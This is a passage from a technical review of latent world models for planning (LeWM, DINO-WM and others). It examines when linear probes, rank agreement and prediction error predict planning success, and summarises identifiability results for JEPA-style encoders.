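In the worked example, μ is 1, L is 10 and ε is 0. The condition fails because it requires 1.00 to exceed 3.2. If the encoder stretched the first coordinate only twofold, 1.00 would need to exceed only 0.64, so the condition would hold and the planner would be guaranteed to choose plan 1.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Wang and colleagues don't try to estimate μ and L for a trained encoder. A low average training loss doesn't establish ε either, because ε has to hold for even the worst rollout. The inequality still shows that plans with similar real costs are the easiest to misorder. CEM produces more of these plans as it narrows its search.

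Wang and colleagues measure the alignment between latent and real costs in two ways. For Plan-Real Spearman, they take 30 start-goal pairs, draw 64 random action sequences for each, and run every sequence in both the world model and the simulator. They compute Spearman's ρ between the two costs for each pair and average the 30 results. They calculate CEM-stage Spearman the same way, but use 15 pairs and take the plans from the first, sixteenth and last rounds of an actual 30-round search. For the last round, they include only the 30 best-scoring plans.

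### Similar probe scores, different success

To improve alignment, Wang and colleagues added two small networks, or heads, to LeWM during training. The inverse-dynamics head takes the latents of two successive frames and predicts the actions taken between them, which requires different actions to change the latent in distinguishable ways. The goal-action head takes the current latent and the latent of a frame 5, 10 or 15 steps later in the same demonstration, and predicts what the demonstrator did next. Each head adds its squared error, weighted by 0.1, to LeWM's loss. They call the full model DA-LeWM, for "decision-aligned". They discard both heads after training, so DA-LeWM uses the same planner and cost function as LeWM.

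The table shows results on PushT after one pass through the training data. The first three columns give the R² of linear probes for the simulator's state, the action between two frames, and the demonstrator's action given a goal.

| Model | State | Action | Goal action | Plan-Real Spearman | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.280 | 49.3 |
| Inverse-dynamics head only | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.420 | 64.0 |
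| Four heads | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.410 | 71.3 |
| DA-LeWM | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.412 | 92.7 |

Each probe score differs by at most 0.03 between models, while success rates span 43.4 percentage points. The model with four heads also learned to predict a reward and a value. Wang and colleagues found that these targets used the wrong coordinates of the state, so that model's result can't show whether reward and value heads help.

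The inverse-dynamics head changed the geometry as expected. The correlation (ρ) between the size of an action and how far the latent moved was −0.03 in LeWM, 0.38 with this head alone, and 0.43 in DA-LeWM.

### What rank agreement leaves unexplained

Better ranking of random plans can't fully explain DA-LeWM's success rate. The inverse-dynamics model has slightly higher Plan-Real agreement than DA-LeWM, 0.420 compared with 0.412, but it succeeds 28.7 points less often. The inverse-dynamics head accounts for all of the improvement in ranking but only about a third of the improvement in success.

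The later rounds of the search don't explain the difference either.

| Model | First round | Sixteenth round | 30 best plans in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.403 | 0.227 | 0.036 |
| Inverse-dynamics head only | 0.523 | 0.261 | −0.089 |
| DA-LeWM | 0.536 | 0.253 | −0.011 |

By the end of the search, all three models rank their best plans about as well as chance. This may do little harm if those plans all end near the goal, but a rank correlation can't show whether they do. It measures only how well plans are ordered within one model's search, so two models could have the same ρ even if one model's final plans end much closer to the goal. Comparing the average real cost of the final plans would test this directly.

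The definition of real cost may obscure another difference. On PushT, real cost is the unweighted distance over seven numbers: the positions of the agent and the block, the block's angle, and the agent's velocity. An angle error of 20°, enough to fail the task, is 0.35 radians, so it counts the same as a position error of 0.35 units, although the task tolerates position errors of almost 20 units. A model could therefore get much better at ranking plans by the block's angle with hardly any change in its Plan-Real score.

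Wang and colleagues trained each configuration once and tested it on 150 episodes, so the reported spread for each success rate doesn't include variation between training runs. Changing the weight of the goal-action head provides a partial check. Success was 63.3% at a weight of 0.03, 92.7% at 0.1 and 89.3% at 0.3. The models with the two higher weights were trained separately and both reached about 90%, so a single lucky run is a less likely explanation. A second run at 0.1 also gave similar rank agreement (0.436).

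Much of the 43-point gap reflects how fast the models learn. After ten passes through the data, DA-LeWM reached 98.7% on PushT, only 2.7 points above LeWM's published 96%. The early result still matters for anyone who uses probes to monitor training, because after one pass LeWM's state probe scored as high as DA-LeWM's, but LeWM's planner failed in half of the episodes.

The benefit was smaller on the other tasks. After one pass, DA-LeWM raised success on Cube from 62.7% to 73.3% and on Reacher from 82.0% to 84.0%, though the Reacher gain is within the noise. Rank agreement on Reacher was about 0.5 with or without the heads. Wang and colleagues could not measure it reliably on Cube, because most random plans never touch the cube and so have the same real cost. On TwoRoom, DA-LeWM reached 96.0% after ten passes, compared with LeWM's published 87%, but this is weak evidence for the heads because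 Wang and colleagues' own LeWM reached 98.0% after one pass.

### LeWM's own probe table

LeWM's original paper also contains evidence that probe results and planning performance do not always match. Maes and colleagues fitted linear probes to three models on PushT. Each cell in the first three rows gives the mean squared error, followed by Pearson's r.

| | DINO-WM | PLDM | LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
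| Agent position | 1.888 / 0.977 | 0.090 / 0.955 | 0.052 / 0.974 |
| Block position | 0.006 / 0.997 | 0.122 / 0.938 | 0.029 / 0.986 |
| Block angle | 0.050 / 0.979 | 0.446 / 0.745 | 0.187 / 0.902 |
| Planning success (%) | 92 or 74 | 78 | 96 |

LeWM has better probe scores than PLDM on every row and by both measures, and it also plans better. The scores are misleading for DINO-WM, which plans worse than LeWM despite having the best scores for the block's position and angle, the quantities that a block-pushing task would seem to need most.

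For the agent's position, the best model depends on the metric. LeWM has the lowest squared error, and DINO-WM's is 36 times as large. But DINO-WM has the highest r, which is unaffected by a constant offset or a wrong scale. Someone who chose a model by r would pick DINO-WM for all three quantities. With a small network as the probe, DINO-WM's squared error for the agent's position falls to 0.003, slightly below LeWM's 0.004, so its features contain the position.

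Maes and colleagues report a 92% success rate for DINO-WM over repeated training runs, while Wang and colleagues list 74%. The gap may arise because Maes and colleagues tested DINO-WM both with and without direct readings of the agent's own state. LeWM ranks first with either figure, but the order of the other two models depends on which figure is right.

On TwoRoom, the model with the worst linear probe plans best. DINO-WM's linear probe for the agent's position has an r of 0.824, compared with 0.996 for both PLDM and LeWM, yet DINO-WM succeeds in 100% of episodes, PLDM in 97% and LeWM in 87%. A nonlinear probe shows that DINO-WM does encode the position, but its r is at least 0.999 for all three models, so it can't help choose between them. Maes and colleagues conclude that LeWM does worse because of something other than missing information, such as the dynamics model or the planning procedure.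 Hu and colleagues' results suggest that LeWM's distances are part of the cause, since training them to match the state raised its success more on TwoRoom than on any other task.

### Changing the cost or the latent space

One remedy is to keep the encoder unchanged and replace the distance with a learned cost. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) lists several attempts, including networks that estimate how many steps separate two latents. But a learned cost can be worse than the distance it replaces. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) compared the ordinary distance with a learned measure of time to the goal on one fixed model. On PushT, success was 86.0% with the distance and 69.0% with the learned measure. On Reacher, the learned measure was slightly better, at 97.0% compared with 95.0%.

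Other methods keep the straight-line distance but reshape the latent space to make that distance a better guide. Temporal straightening, for example, straightens curved latent paths. If an agent's latent has to travel three quarters of the way around a circle of radius 1 to reach its goal, the straight-line distance at the start is 1.41. After a third of the journey, the latent is directly opposite the goal and the distance has risen to 2. A planner that looks only a short way ahead would reject these correct first steps because they increase the distance.

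Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, add a loss that penalises changes of direction between successive steps:

loss = 1 − cos(zₜ₊₁ − zₜ, zₜ₊₂ − zₜ₊₁)

The loss is 0 when two successive steps point the same way and 2 when the second reverses the first. The main tests used a gradient-descent planner, which repeatedly adjusts the actions to lower the cost. With an encoder trained from scratch, one vector per image, and replanning after every step, straightening raised the success rate from 68.0% to 97.3% on a navigation task called Wall and from 70.0% to 83.3% on PushT.

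Straightening also made latent distances in a maze resemble the number of steps needed to reach the target, even though the training data contained inefficient routes. Goals 50 steps away remained hard on PushT. With an encoder that kept a grid of vectors per image, success rose only from 29.3% to 33.3% on those PushT goals, but from 48.0% to 98.7% in a medium-sized maze. Wang, Bounou and colleagues attribute the remaining failures on long tasks largely to prediction errors that build up during the rollout.

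Control-geometry straightening uses the actions as well. Fu and Ning (2026), in *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning*, compare the angles between actions with the angles between the latent movements they cause:

loss = average of [cos(Δzₜ, Δzₛ) − cos(aₜ, aₛ)]²

Here Δzₜ is the change in the latent after action aₜ, and the average is over pairs of steps t and s in a short clip. The loss encourages opposite pushes to move the latent in opposite directions. The table shows LeWM's success rate, in percent, before and after adding the loss. MPPI is a sampling planner like CEM, but it averages all the candidates, giving more weight to those with lower costs.

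| Planner | PushT | Cube | TwoRoom | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 89.3 → 92.0 | 63.3 → 76.7 | 76.7 → 95.3 | 83.3 → 80.7 |
| MPPI | 64.0 → 77.3 | 59.3 → 79.3 | 92.0 → 97.3 | 65.3 → 66.7 |
| Gradient descent | 85.3 → 89.3 | 59.3 → 71.3 | 41.3 → 70.7 | 76.7 → 82.0 |

Fu and Ning also fitted linear probes that predict physical movement from the change in the latent. On PushT, planning improved and the probe's R² for the agent's movement rose from 0.81 to 0.90. On Reacher, gradient-descent planning improved although the R² for the movement of the arm's tip fell from 0.95 to 0.90. The changes in planning success on Reacher are close to the variation between test runs, so this is only weak evidence that planning can improve while decoding gets worse.

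Reacher is a poor fit for the method because the same action moves the arm's tip in different directions depending on the arm's pose. A network given only the action could not predict the tip's movement (R² of −0.006), but one that also received the current state reached 0.98.

*Bilinear World Models* goes further and restricts the predictor itself. Pariente, Boero and colleagues (2026) use LeWM's encoder design with the rule

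zₜ₊₁ = Azₜ + M(zₜ)aₜ

where A is a learned matrix and M(zₜ) is another matrix that depends on the current latent in a restricted way. The encoder has to find latents that follow this rule. The rule also makes it cheap to calculate how a small change in each action would move the end of the rollout, and their planner uses this to improve a plan directly instead of sampling hundreds of alternatives. The model succeeded in 99% of Cube episodes, 17 points more than the best rival they tested, and in 90% on PushT. Planning took 0.7 to 3.1 seconds per episode, compared with several minutes for the rivals.

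These gains can't be credited to the latent space alone, because Pariente and colleagues also changed the planner and added a network that corrects the predictor's errors during planning. The new planner did not work as well on LeWM, so the speed seems to depend on combining the planner with the restricted dynamics.

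## Does lower prediction error lead to better plans?

A probe on the encoder does not test the predictor, which the planner uses to compare actions. Prediction error measures the predictor's accuracy and needs no labels, so researchers routinely use it to choose between world models. But it can also mislead. In several recent experiments, training reduced prediction error substantially but barely improved the planner's choices.

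### Objective mismatch

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "objective mismatch" for training a model to give the recorded next state a high likelihood, then using it to earn reward, which the training ignores. The paper compares 1,000 models of CartPole and 2,400 models of half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, all of which predicted the simulator's state directly, without an encoder. Models that gave expert runs a higher likelihood tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data covering the whole range of states.

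They also made a model worse for control without making it less accurate. Starting from a CartPole model with a reward of 176, they searched for changes to its last layer that would lower the reward but not the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly.

*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why a more accurate model may not lead to better control. An agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or it may never expose the mistakes of an inaccurate one. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) sorts the proposed remedies for this mismatch into categories. *World-in-World* (2025) found that good-looking video from generators used as world models did not guarantee success, and that whether the video followed the agent's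 actions mattered more than how good it looked.

In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) added errors of known size to an exact model of an 8 by 8 grid world, where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, and six of them, such as the position of a wandering distractor, are irrelevant to the task. Two noisy versions of the model had almost the same total error (0.151 and 0.152), but the agent succeeded 97% of the time when the noise affected only the irrelevant numbers and 37% when it affected the relevant ones too. Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error on the relevant numbers.

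The planner in this experiment uses only the six relevant numbers, so errors in the others could not have harmed its plans. LeWM's planner measures distance over the whole latent, so a wrong prediction about a distractor can change its choice. Limiting a planner to the relevant numbers also requires knowing in advance which ones are relevant. Wang, Fan and Huang tried to estimate relevance from a learned model and got a negative result.

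### Errors that every action shares

*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, by Min, Li and colleagues, divides the error in a way that requires no list of relevant quantities. Suppose a planner compares K action sequences from one starting state. Sequence j really ends at the latent zⱼ, and the model predicts pⱼ. If z̄ and p̄ are the averages over all K sequences, then

(1/K) Σ ‖pⱼ − zⱼ‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + (1/K) Σ ‖(pⱼ − p̄) − (zⱼ − z̄)‖²

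The first term on the right is the error in the average outcome, which is the same for every sequence. The second is the error in how outcomes differ between sequences.

Take two actions on a line, A and B, that really end at 0 and 2.

| | A ends at | B ends at | Squared error | Choice if goal is 0 | Choice if goal is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0 | 2 | – | A | B |
| Model 1 | 10 | 12 | 100, all shared | A | A (wrong) |
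| Model 2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.21, all in the differences | B (wrong) | A (wrong) |

Model 1 has about 80 times the error of model 2, but it leads to the right choice for one of the two goals, while model 2 leads to the right choice for neither.

Model 1's mistake with the goal at 2 means that shared error isn't harmless. With squared distance as the cost, it changes the cost of sequence i relative to sequence j by

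2 (p̄ − z̄) · (pᵢ − pⱼ)

Here that is 2 × 10 × (10 − 12) = −40, which favours A. When the goal is 0, A is better by 4, but the shared error makes it appear better by 44. When the goal is 2, B is better by 4, but the shared error makes A appear better by 36.

In a latent with many dimensions, the effect of a shared error depends on its direction as well as its size. The error doesn't change the planner's choice if it points in a direction along which the predictions don't differ. For example, if the true end points were (0, 0) and (2, 0) and the model predicted (0, 10) and (2, 10), the squared error would still be 100, but the product above would be zero and the planner would choose correctly for every goal.

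### Correcting one kind of error at a time

Min and colleagues tested which kind of error does more damage in four model families: PLDM, DINO-WM, DreamerV3 and PreJEPA, another predictor built on DINOv2's features. For each of the four usual tasks, they ran 300 action sequences from each of 256 new starts in the simulator, taking the sequences from the last round of LeWM's search. They then corrected the predictions in two ways. One replaced p̄ with z̄, which removes the shared error. The other kept p̄ and replaced the predicted differences with the real ones. Both corrections need the real outcomes, so a planner couldn't use them. The researchers judged each correction by how well the latent costs ranked the sequences by physical error, and by how large the physical error was for the 30 lowest-cost sequences.

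The shared error was larger than the error in the differences in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting the differences gave a better ranking and a better top 30 than correcting the shared error, even though it left more squared error. The other ten combinations did not show this full reversal, but correcting the shared error did not reliably give a better ranking or a better top 30 in any of the 16.

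DINO-WM on Reacher was an extreme case in an earlier run with 64 starts per task. Physical error is measured in units of the success threshold, so a value below 1 counts as reaching the goal.

| Correction | Squared error removed | Rank agreement | Physical error of top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.633 | 1.27 |
| Shared error | 92.4% | 0.635 | 1.41 |
| Differences | 7.6% | 0.836 | 0.91 |

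Removing more than nine tenths of the error left the ranking where it was.

The second correction supplies 300 true vectors per start and the first supplies only one. The comparison favours the second in that respect, so it doesn't show which error would be more worthwhile to train away. The proportions also depend on the candidates. When Min and colleagues used four other action sequences per start, the differences accounted for most of the error in 15 of 16 combinations.

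A separate study of LeWM found the opposite on two tasks. After each correction, the researchers chose 30 action sequences, averaged them and ran the average in the simulator. Correcting the shared error led to better results than correcting the differences on PushT and Reacher, while neither was reliably better on TwoRoom and Cube. Averaging did not cause this pattern, because the 30 sequences showed the same tendency when run individually. Taken together, the two studies show that neither kind of error is always the better one to correct first. They used different models, starting points and measures, and nobody has established which of these explains the conflicting results.

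### Finding where the ranking fails

A researcher can also use the simulator runs to check whether poor rankings come from the predictor or the representation. The same 300 sequences are scored twice, first by the distance from the predicted latent to the goal, then by the distance from the encoding of the real end point to the goal. If the second ranking is much better, the representation contained the order and the prediction lost it. If both rankings are poor, a perfect predictor would not help. Each cell gives the rank agreement with physical error for predicted end points, then for real ones, over 64 starts.

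| Model | PushT | TwoRoom | Reacher | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.193 → 0.631 | 0.060 → 0.300 | 0.464 → 0.975 | 0.020 → 0.033 |
| PLDM | 0.267 → 0.549 | 0.093 → 0.322 | 0.444 → 0.737 | 0.004 → −0.052 |
| PreJEPA | 0.097 → 0.516 | 0.080 → 0.642 | 0.518 → 0.793 | 0.035 → −0.001 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.017 → 0.293 | 0.137 → 0.700 | 0.270 → 0.740 | 0.013 → −0.042 |
| DINO-WM | 0.278 → 0.564 | 0.117 → 0.707 | 0.633 → 0.700 | 0.033 → −0.004 |

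On Reacher, LeWM's latent distance ranks sequences almost perfectly when the end points are real, so the errors there come from the predictor. On PushT, real end points improved both the ranking and the top 30 for all five models. LeWM's two rankings share an average of only 2.6 to 4.1 of their top 30 sequences, depending on the task, which is close to the 3 expected by chance. Missing context can also explain part of a poor score. Giving PLDM all the real frames available before each start raised its agreement for predicted end points on Reacher from 0.444 to 0.718.

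On Cube, by contrast, none of the five models ranks the sequences better than chance even with real end points, which suggests the problem lies in the representation, the distance or the goal image. Ties don't explain the result, because agreement stayed near zero in a larger sample restricted to starts where all 300 physical errors were distinct. Hu and colleagues compared latent and state distances on Cube and found similarly poor agreement for LeWM. Agreement was better for DINO-WM, but they used ordinary pairs of frames, which probably differ more than the end points of sequences from the last round of a search.

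Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, ran a similar test on LeWM and DINO-WM but reached a different conclusion about Cube. They looked only at the sequence with the lowest cost, and counted it as a good choice if it ended within a quarter of the success radius of the best one available. In every combination of model and task, including Cube, using real end points would have prevented most bad choices. These preventable failures occurred in 28% to 94% of states, while choices based on real end points also failed in at most 20%.

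Both findings could be right. A distance might identify a sequence that ends almost exactly at the goal but rank all the others randomly. Scoring one set of Cube candidates with both measures would test this.

### Error falls faster than ranking improves

Min and colleagues also followed LeWM through its ten epochs of training. On PushT, the total error fell by 82% between the first epoch and the last. The shared part fell by 88%, but the error in the differences fell by only 22%. Rank agreement rose from 0.056 to 0.188, but it had been 0.312 one epoch earlier, so the final figure is unstable. The error fell by 68% on TwoRoom and 28% on Cube, but ranking did not reliably improve on either.

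Success rates can likewise level off while prediction error keeps falling. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, trained the published LeWM for five more epochs on PushT, in three separate runs. They measured the error in physical terms by applying a decoder, trained on encodings of real images, to the predicted latents. In the first extra epoch, the error fell by 32% and success rose from 90.0% to 94.4%. Over the next four epochs, the error fell by another 11%, but success ended at 94.7%. Across the 15 checkpoints from these five epochs, the correlation between error and success was −0.01.

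A ceiling on success doesn't fully explain the plateau. When the block started in a part of the table that was rare in the training data, success rose from 80% before the extra training to 89% after one epoch, then stopped rising. However, Cheung and He estimate that a single test of 50 episodes can't detect differences smaller than about 4 to 7 points, so the later epochs could have had a small benefit that wasn't detected.

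On TwoRoom the same treatment cut the error by 93%, and the success rate changed by −0.7 points, well within the noise.

Lu and colleagues looked for a measure that could distinguish reductions in prediction error that improve planning from those that don't. They continued training six published model-task combinations, using three training recipes for each. Prediction error fell in all 18 cases, but on the first set of test states the planner's choices reliably improved in only seven. In two of the cases, error fell by the same 23%. On a fresh set of states, training closed 57% of the gap between choosing plans by their predicted end points and choosing them by their real ones for DINO-WM on PushT, but only 8% for LeWM on Cube, which was indistinguishable from no improvement.

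Their measure, the decision-relevant residual, is

√(1 − r²)

where r is Pearson's correlation between the predicted and real latent costs of the candidates at one start. If r is zero or negative, the residual is set at 1. Adding the same amount to every cost, or multiplying them all by the same positive factor, leaves the order of the plans unchanged, and it leaves r unchanged too. In the example with two actions, model 1 has a residual of 0 when the goal is at 0 and a residual of 1 when the goal is at 2.

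Across the 18 cases, the drop in this residual had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the later improvement in choices. The correlation for the drop in squared error was 0.61, so ordinary prediction error is still somewhat informative. The gap between the two figures is uncertain because the 18 cases come from only six combinations of model and task. Lu and colleagues had committed in advance to a different measure, the share of candidate pairs in the right order, which had a correlation of 0.73. The residual also can't detect a misleading latent distance, because it is measured against the real latent cost.

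### Training on the differences

If errors in the differences between outcomes spoil a ranking, a loss that targets those errors should improve planning. Min and colleagues tested this in 72 training runs, covering six losses, four tasks and three random seeds. They froze LeWM's encoder and updated only the predictor, using 2,000 starts per task and executing four action sequences from each. One loss was plain squared error, and the others added terms such as one for the direction of the differences.

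They then ran the full planner with the original model and with three of the six losses, on 256 episodes per task. The "steps" loss also matches the change in the latent at every step, and the "branches" loss also matches the local arrangement of outcomes from different actions. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Original | Squared error | Steps | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
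| PushT | 89.1 | 82.4 | 83.1 | 82.4 |
| TwoRoom | 85.9 | 86.2 | 85.5 | 86.3 |
| Reacher | 59.0 | 58.5 | 56.1 | 59.5 |
| Cube | 63.7 | 64.6 | 65.8 | 64.6 |

Neither added term gave a confirmed gain over plain squared error on any task. On Reacher, the "steps" loss lowered the error in the differences by 8.4%, while success changed by −2.3 points, with an interval from −8.1 to +3.5, so a benefit of a few points remains possible. The clearest change was on PushT, where extra training with squared error lowered success by 6.6 points compared with the original model.

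That loss of success is odd at first sight, because the same training had lowered the error in the differences. It did so mostly by shrinking them. Let g be the size of the predicted differences relative to the real ones, and c the cosine of the angle between the two. The error in the differences, relative to their real size, is

1 + g² − 2gc

Suppose the predicted differences point in a poor direction, with c = 0.3. At the correct size (g = 1), the error is 1.4. Shrinking them to g = 0.3 lowers the error to 0.91 without improving their direction. Predicting that all actions lead to the same place would give an error of 1, which is still lower than the error at the correct size. Over rollouts of 20 prediction steps on PushT, g fell from 0.71 to 0.25 and the direction did not reliably improve.

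Smaller differences don't necessarily make planning worse, though. If every difference shrinks by the same factor, the order of the costs may hardly change. In *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models*, Zhu, Li and Zhu (2026) trained LeWM with increasing amounts of the temporal straightening loss and measured how strongly the predicted next latent responds to a small change in the action. On Cube, the strongest setting reduced the squared size of this response by 83%, and the success rate rose from 76.7% to 87.3%. On PushT, a weaker setting reduced it by 52%, and the success rate fell from 94.7% to 54.7%.

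Zhu and colleagues also altered the predictions of trained models without changing their weights. They kept the prediction for the action at the centre of the search fixed and rescaled part of the difference between it and the predictions for other actions. This affected which action sequences CEM selected and how often the agent succeeded, by amounts that varied between tasks and models. The result is direct evidence that predicted differences between actions influence plans, but it doesn't show how large those differences should be.

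An easier remedy is to combine several models without changing how they are trained. When cost estimates are noisy, a planner that picks the sequence with the lowest estimate tends to pick one whose cost is underestimated. Lu and colleagues therefore trained three versions of a model with different random seeds, put their costs on a common scale, averaged them and added a penalty where the versions disagreed. On PushT with LeWM, success was 92.0%, compared with 89.6% for single versions. A single version that tried three times as many sequences, and so used the same computation, reached 89.3%. Over nine comparisons planned in advance, the average gain was only 0.5 points. The three versions start from the same model and share most of their errors, which averaging can't remove.

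### Almost no error at all

The models with the lowest prediction errors in this literature barely work. Min and colleagues compared LeWMs trained with and without SIGReg. Removing SIGReg cut the error after five prediction steps by more than four orders of magnitude, to about 0.000002, because the encoder had collapsed and there was almost nothing left to predict. Success rates fell from 92% to 2% on PushT, from 88% to 40% on TwoRoom, from 56% to 18% on Reacher and from 74% to 48% on Cube, where random actions also achieve 48%. These figures come from older runs with different numbers of test episodes, but the gaps on the first three tasks are far too large for that to matter.

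A model can also plan well with a very large prediction error. *VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026) applies value equivalence to reaching goals. Its encoder and predictor learn only to predict a value that depends on how many steps later the goal appears in the recording, and don't have to match the next latent. When Hu and Xu replaced this loss with ordinary latent prediction, the prediction error fell by one to eight orders of magnitude on four datasets, but the success rate improved on none of them. It dropped from 78.4% to 28.0% on a dataset where the agent manipulates several household objects, and from 79.2% to 0% on one where the agent moves a cube using camera images.

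The drop to 0% was another collapse. Hu and Xu's architecture has no equivalent of SIGReg, so this comparison is a poor test of latent prediction with safeguards against collapse. The original version is more informative, because it reached most of its goals on both datasets even though its predicted latents were far from the ones the encoder later produced.

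## When does a linear probe give the right answer?

A linear probe would be completely reliable if the latent were a linear copy of the hidden variables behind the images, such as positions and angles. One training method provably produces such a latent, but only under idealised assumptions. There is also practical evidence for probes, since world models trained to make the physical state easier to decode often plan better.

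### A latent that copies the world

Call the hidden variables s. The world turns them into an image, and the encoder turns the image into a latent z. The encoder linearly identifies the variables if

z = Ms

for some invertible matrix M. A linear probe with weights M⁻¹ then recovers every variable with an R² of 1.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that LeJEPA can achieve this. LeJEPA is a method for training encoders and the source of LeWM's SIGReg. It has no predictor. It takes pairs of related images, such as two nearby video frames, and minimises the squared distance between their latents, while SIGReg keeps the latents close to a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction.

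The proof assumes that the hidden variables are independent of one another and that their distribution is stationary, meaning that it is the same for both images. Each variable's next value must be a function of its current value plus independent noise. The main theorem then specialises to Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1 that follow the rule

s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is the correlation between a variable's values in the two images. The image must also determine the variables, and the latent must have exactly as many coordinates as there are variables. If training reaches the lowest possible loss, then z = Qs, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

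The proof works by showing that any curved function of the variables is harder to predict than the variables themselves. Suppose ρ is 0.9. A variable then has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value, but its square has a correlation of only 0.9², or 0.81, with the next square. A suitable cubic function has a correlation of 0.9³, or 0.73. If a latent coordinate has shares w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on of its variance in linear, quadratic, cubic and higher terms, its correlation between the two images is

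w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

The shares add up to one, so the correlation is at most ρ, and only a purely linear coordinate reaches that maximum. When ρ = 0.9, a coordinate that is half linear and half quadratic has a correlation of 0.855. For coordinates with variance 1, the loss is 2 minus twice the correlation, so the half-quadratic coordinate has a loss of 0.29, compared with 0.20 for a linear one. The lowest loss therefore requires every coordinate to be linear. The coordinates must also be uncorrelated with variance 1, which leaves only rotations and reflections.

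Klindt and colleagues also prove that only the Gaussian distribution has this guarantee in their wider class of worlds. With other distributions, the most predictable function of a variable is curved, so a linear probe would make errors even if the latent determined the variable exactly.

### What a rotation guarantees for planning

The theorem shows that the map from the hidden variables to the latent space is a rotation, which is a stronger result than showing that it is a general matrix M. A rotation preserves all distances, so a planner that minimises latent distance to the goal ranks plans exactly as it would using the hidden variables. Adding a uniform scaling would not change this ranking. A general M allows an equally good probe but can reorder the plans, as the stretched latent did in the earlier example.

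However, the latent space preserves distances between states after every variable has been scaled to variance 1, and these may not be the distances that matter to the task. Suppose a block's horizontal position has a standard deviation of 10 cm in the training data and its vertical position has a standard deviation of 1 cm. A plan that misses the goal by 5 cm horizontally is 0.5 away from it in the latent space, while a plan that misses by 2 cm vertically is 2 away. The planner picks the first plan, which ends physically further from the goal, even though the theorem holds exactly.

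The guarantee covers only the encoder. Klindt and colleagues' planning theorem assumes that the planner is given the correct effects of actions in the latent space, but a world model still has to learn those effects.

### Tests of the theorem

In simulations that met the assumptions, Klindt and colleagues scrambled between 2 and 4,096 hidden variables with an invertible nonlinear function and trained an encoder on the result. Linear regression on the scrambled data recovered the variables with an R² of 0.73 to 0.78. With regression on the encoder's latents, R² was above 0.999 for up to 2,048 variables. It fell to 0.66 with 4,096 variables, but larger training batches restored it to 0.999.

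They then trained encoders on images of the Reacher arm, whose hidden variables are two joint angles. R² reached 0.95 when they sampled the angles from the Gaussian rule, but it was much lower when they used frames from recordings of an agent trained to control the arm. The table shows some of the gaps they tried between the two frames in a pair. The reverse R² measures how well the joint angles predict the latent, so it is low if the latent contains much besides a linear copy of the angles.

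| Frames apart | Correlation between frames, joints 1 and 2 | Probe R², joints 1 and 2 | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000, 0.999 | 0.71, −0.03 | −0.39 |
| 2 | 0.999, 0.996 | 0.73, 0.01 | −0.47 |
| 8 | 0.992, 0.982 | 0.80, 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.915, 0.863 | 0.55, 0.77 | 0.44 |

The second joint's scores are probably near zero because its angle changes faster than the first joint's. The theorem assumes that every variable has the same ρ, and its conclusion can fail if some variables change much faster than others. At a gap of two frames, the square of the first joint's angle would have a correlation of about 0.999², or 0.998, which is higher than the second joint's 0.996. Training would then favour a latent that stores the slow joint twice, once as its square, and omits the fast one. Klindt and colleagues saw this replacement in a separate simulation. At a gap of 64 frames the speeds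 are close enough, but the reverse R² is still only 0.44. The recorded angles also violate other assumptions of the theorem, since they aren't Gaussian and the joints have limits.

The planning test used a straight line in the latent space between the start and goal images, and took the arm positions nearest to that line as the path. With the encoder trained on Gaussian samples, the paths were about as short as straight lines between the start and goal joint angles. The encoder trained on recordings gave longer paths. Across all the encoders, a higher linear R² went with shorter paths, so here a probe predicted how useful the latent space was for planning, although the test involved no actions or learned dynamics.

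### Assumptions that real tasks break

PushT breaks several of the theorem's assumptions. The agent can move the block only by touching it, so their positions aren't independent and the dynamics aren't linear. A single image doesn't show velocity. LeWM's latent also has far more coordinates than the simulator's state, but the theorem requires both to have the same number.

LeWM also has a predictor that receives actions. In Klindt and colleagues' simulations, adding a predictor that doesn't receive actions barely changed the recovery of the hidden variables (0.989 with no predictor and 0.988 with a small network as the predictor). They have no proof for this case, because a flexible predictor could compensate for a curved latent.

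Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, extend the theorem to worlds with actions, where

s′ = As + Ba + noise

They again assume Gaussian variables and recover the state up to a rotation, along with the effects of actions. This requires two conditions. The least predictable direction of the state must be more predictable than any curved feature, which again limits how much the variables can differ in speed. The recordings must also contain varied actions from the same state. If a demonstrator always pushes left from some position, a model can't learn from the data what pushing right would do. If the actions vary only slightly, a model can have a low training error but be badly wrong about actions the demonstrator rarely took, which are often the ones a planner needs to compare.

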